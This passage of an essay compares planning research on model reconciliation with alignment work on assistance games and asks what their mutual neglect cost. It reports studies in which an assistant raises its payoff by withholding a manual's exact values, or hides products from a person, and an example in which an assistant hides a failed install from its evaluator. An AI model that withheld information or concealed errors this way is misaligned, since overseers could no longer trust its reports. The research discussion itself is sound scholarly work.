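To test whether a state is a bottleneck, the program attaches a large penalty to it and a small reward to the goal. If some plan still has a positive total reward, it can reach the goal without passing through that state. There could be infinitely many possible models, because their probabilities can take any value. But bottlenecks depend only on which outcomes are possible, not on how probable they are, so the program needs to check only a finite number of cases. This improves on assuming a single known P, but if the robot knows nothing about the tourist's beliefs and allows every possible model, almost any state will be a bottleneck in one of them, and the list of possible questions becomes very long.

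Two closely related alignment papers from the same period cite neither of the bridging papers, *Goal Alignment* and *Expectation Alignment*. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues released *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* in December 2024, and Lang and Forré released their paper in February 2025. *Expectation Alignment* was only just out when both appeared, which partly excuses the omission, but *Goal Alignment* had been public since 2023.

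The planning research would have been relevant to both alignment papers. Emmons and colleagues show that a person can form well-calibrated beliefs about the world if they know the assistant's policy, or at least have accurate expectations about what it might be. Lang and Forré wanted games between a person and an assistant to cover people with faulty beliefs. Planning researchers already had a notation for someone whose expectations of a machine are wrong, although it would need considerable adaptation for a game in which both players have private information.

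Work from 2026 gives a similar impression. One paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a workshop on theory of mind, treats research on how people model AI as the most relevant earlier work. Its related work section mentions assistance games and studies of navigation and teaching but omits model reconciliation and the bridging papers, though it notes that it lacks the space to acknowledge everything. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) describes theory of mind and AI alignment as fields that developed independently and seldom refer to each other. It proposes a common formal language for them, three years after *Goal Alignment* connected alignment with a planning framework based on theory of mind. Researchers who propose to unite fields have a reason to emphasise the distance between them, so this is testimony and not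 a measurement of that distance.

Alignment researchers can also find tools in other fields. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) uses the economics of principals and agents, which studies what happens when one party acts on another's behalf. On this account, misalignment arises when someone misspecifies the machine's objective or when the person and the machine have different information. This only partly overlaps with the planners' two models, because a person who knows that they lack information can be cautious, while someone with a confident false belief sees no need to be.

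### What separate work produced

Alignment researchers working without planning's tools proved things that planning researchers had not, including theorems on what feedback can reveal about an evaluator's values. They also worked out how errors in an assumed belief matrix affect the result. *Goal Alignment* has no comparable analysis and would benefit from one, because its guarantee of finding a suitable plan, if one exists, depends on P being right. If the software incorrectly models the user as expecting tea from poor leaves, good leaves won't appear in the simulated final state and the robot will never ask about them.

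A more surprising result, from Emmons and colleagues, concerns assistants that hide information from people whose goals they share. In one example, someone has to choose between two settings for a computer command. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that indicates only which setting is better.

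Suppose the person's choices follow the standard exponential formula with β = 1, so they usually pick the better option but make more mistakes when the options seem close in value. With the summary, they compare an expected value of 4 with 0 and choose correctly 98.2% of the time, for an average value of about 3.93. With the manual, they choose correctly 99.9% of the time when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1, for an average value of about 3.86. The assistant therefore does slightly better by withholding the exact values. This problem cannot arise in the original theory of model reconciliation, because anyone who knows the whole truth recognises the best plan.

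Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, in which the assistant could hide some products from the person and the two knew different things about them. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only lowered the average payoff. The number of products worth hiding increased with the amount of private information the assistant had.

It is hard to say whether these results needed the separation. Emmons and colleagues drew on game theory and on statistical research from the 1950s about when one source of information is better than another. Researchers have limited time to read, and that work may have been more useful for this problem than papers about robots that explain their routes.

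Some philosophers of science, including Philip Kitcher in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), have argued that a research community can benefit from dividing its effort. If one approach to a problem has a 60% chance of working, another has an independent 40% chance, and five researchers are enough to test each, then ten researchers who all choose the first approach have a 60% chance of success. If they split into two groups of five, the chance that at least one group succeeds is 76%. This argument supports working on different approaches, but it doesn't justify ignoring the other group's papers.

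Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) is closer to the present case because it concerns communication itself. In Zollman's simulations, scientists who saw the results of only a few colleagues were more likely to settle on the better of two theories than scientists who saw everyone's results, but they took longer. When everyone sees every result, a run of misleading early results can lead the whole community to abandon the better theory.

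Something like this could have happened here. If Lang and colleagues had started from model reconciliation, they might have concentrated on what evaluators think a program *can* do, and never asked what evaluators' choices reveal about events the evaluators didn't see. But Zollman's scientists choose between rival theories, only one of which is better. The planners' P and the alignment researchers' **B** are compatible, because a person can be wrong about both a machine's abilities and what it has just done. Researchers who learned about one would have had little reason to abandon the other, so the argument for keeping them apart is weaker than in Zollman's model.

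### Why the cost is hard to measure

It is hard to tell how much the separation held back research, because we can't observe what would have happened if these researchers had read one another's work. Even the people who knew most about both sides were slow to connect them. Sreedharan helped to invent model reconciliation in 2017, a year after the paper on assistance games, but *Goal Alignment* did not appear until 2023. Sreedharan may have come across assistance games late, which would be an effect of the separation, or may simply have been busy with other problems or found the two ideas difficult to combine.

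Some apparent missed opportunities may not have been real ones. In the software-installation example, the evaluator's choices do not show how bad they think a hidden failure is. A program like the one in *Goal Alignment*, from planning research, could ask whether they would mind if an install failed and the assistant hid the error. Alignment researchers already knew that people can answer questions, and Emmons and colleagues studied games in which the person can tell the assistant what they want. Lang and colleagues were studying what can be learned from choices alone, which is worth knowing even if a developer can also ask. Some evaluators would also not understand the question well enough to answer it.

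The published record is also selective. Researchers publish successful combinations of ideas from different fields, but they rarely report spending a month reading another field's work and finding nothing useful. Counting only the successes would overstate the harm the separation did.

A better estimate would come from giving several research groups the same unsolved problem and giving only some of them the other field's papers. Even if the groups with those papers did better, someone would still have to establish how useful the extra results were in practice. The practical usefulness of the two bridging papers is unknown because Mechergui and Sreedharan tested both methods on simulated users whose beliefs were already given to the software.
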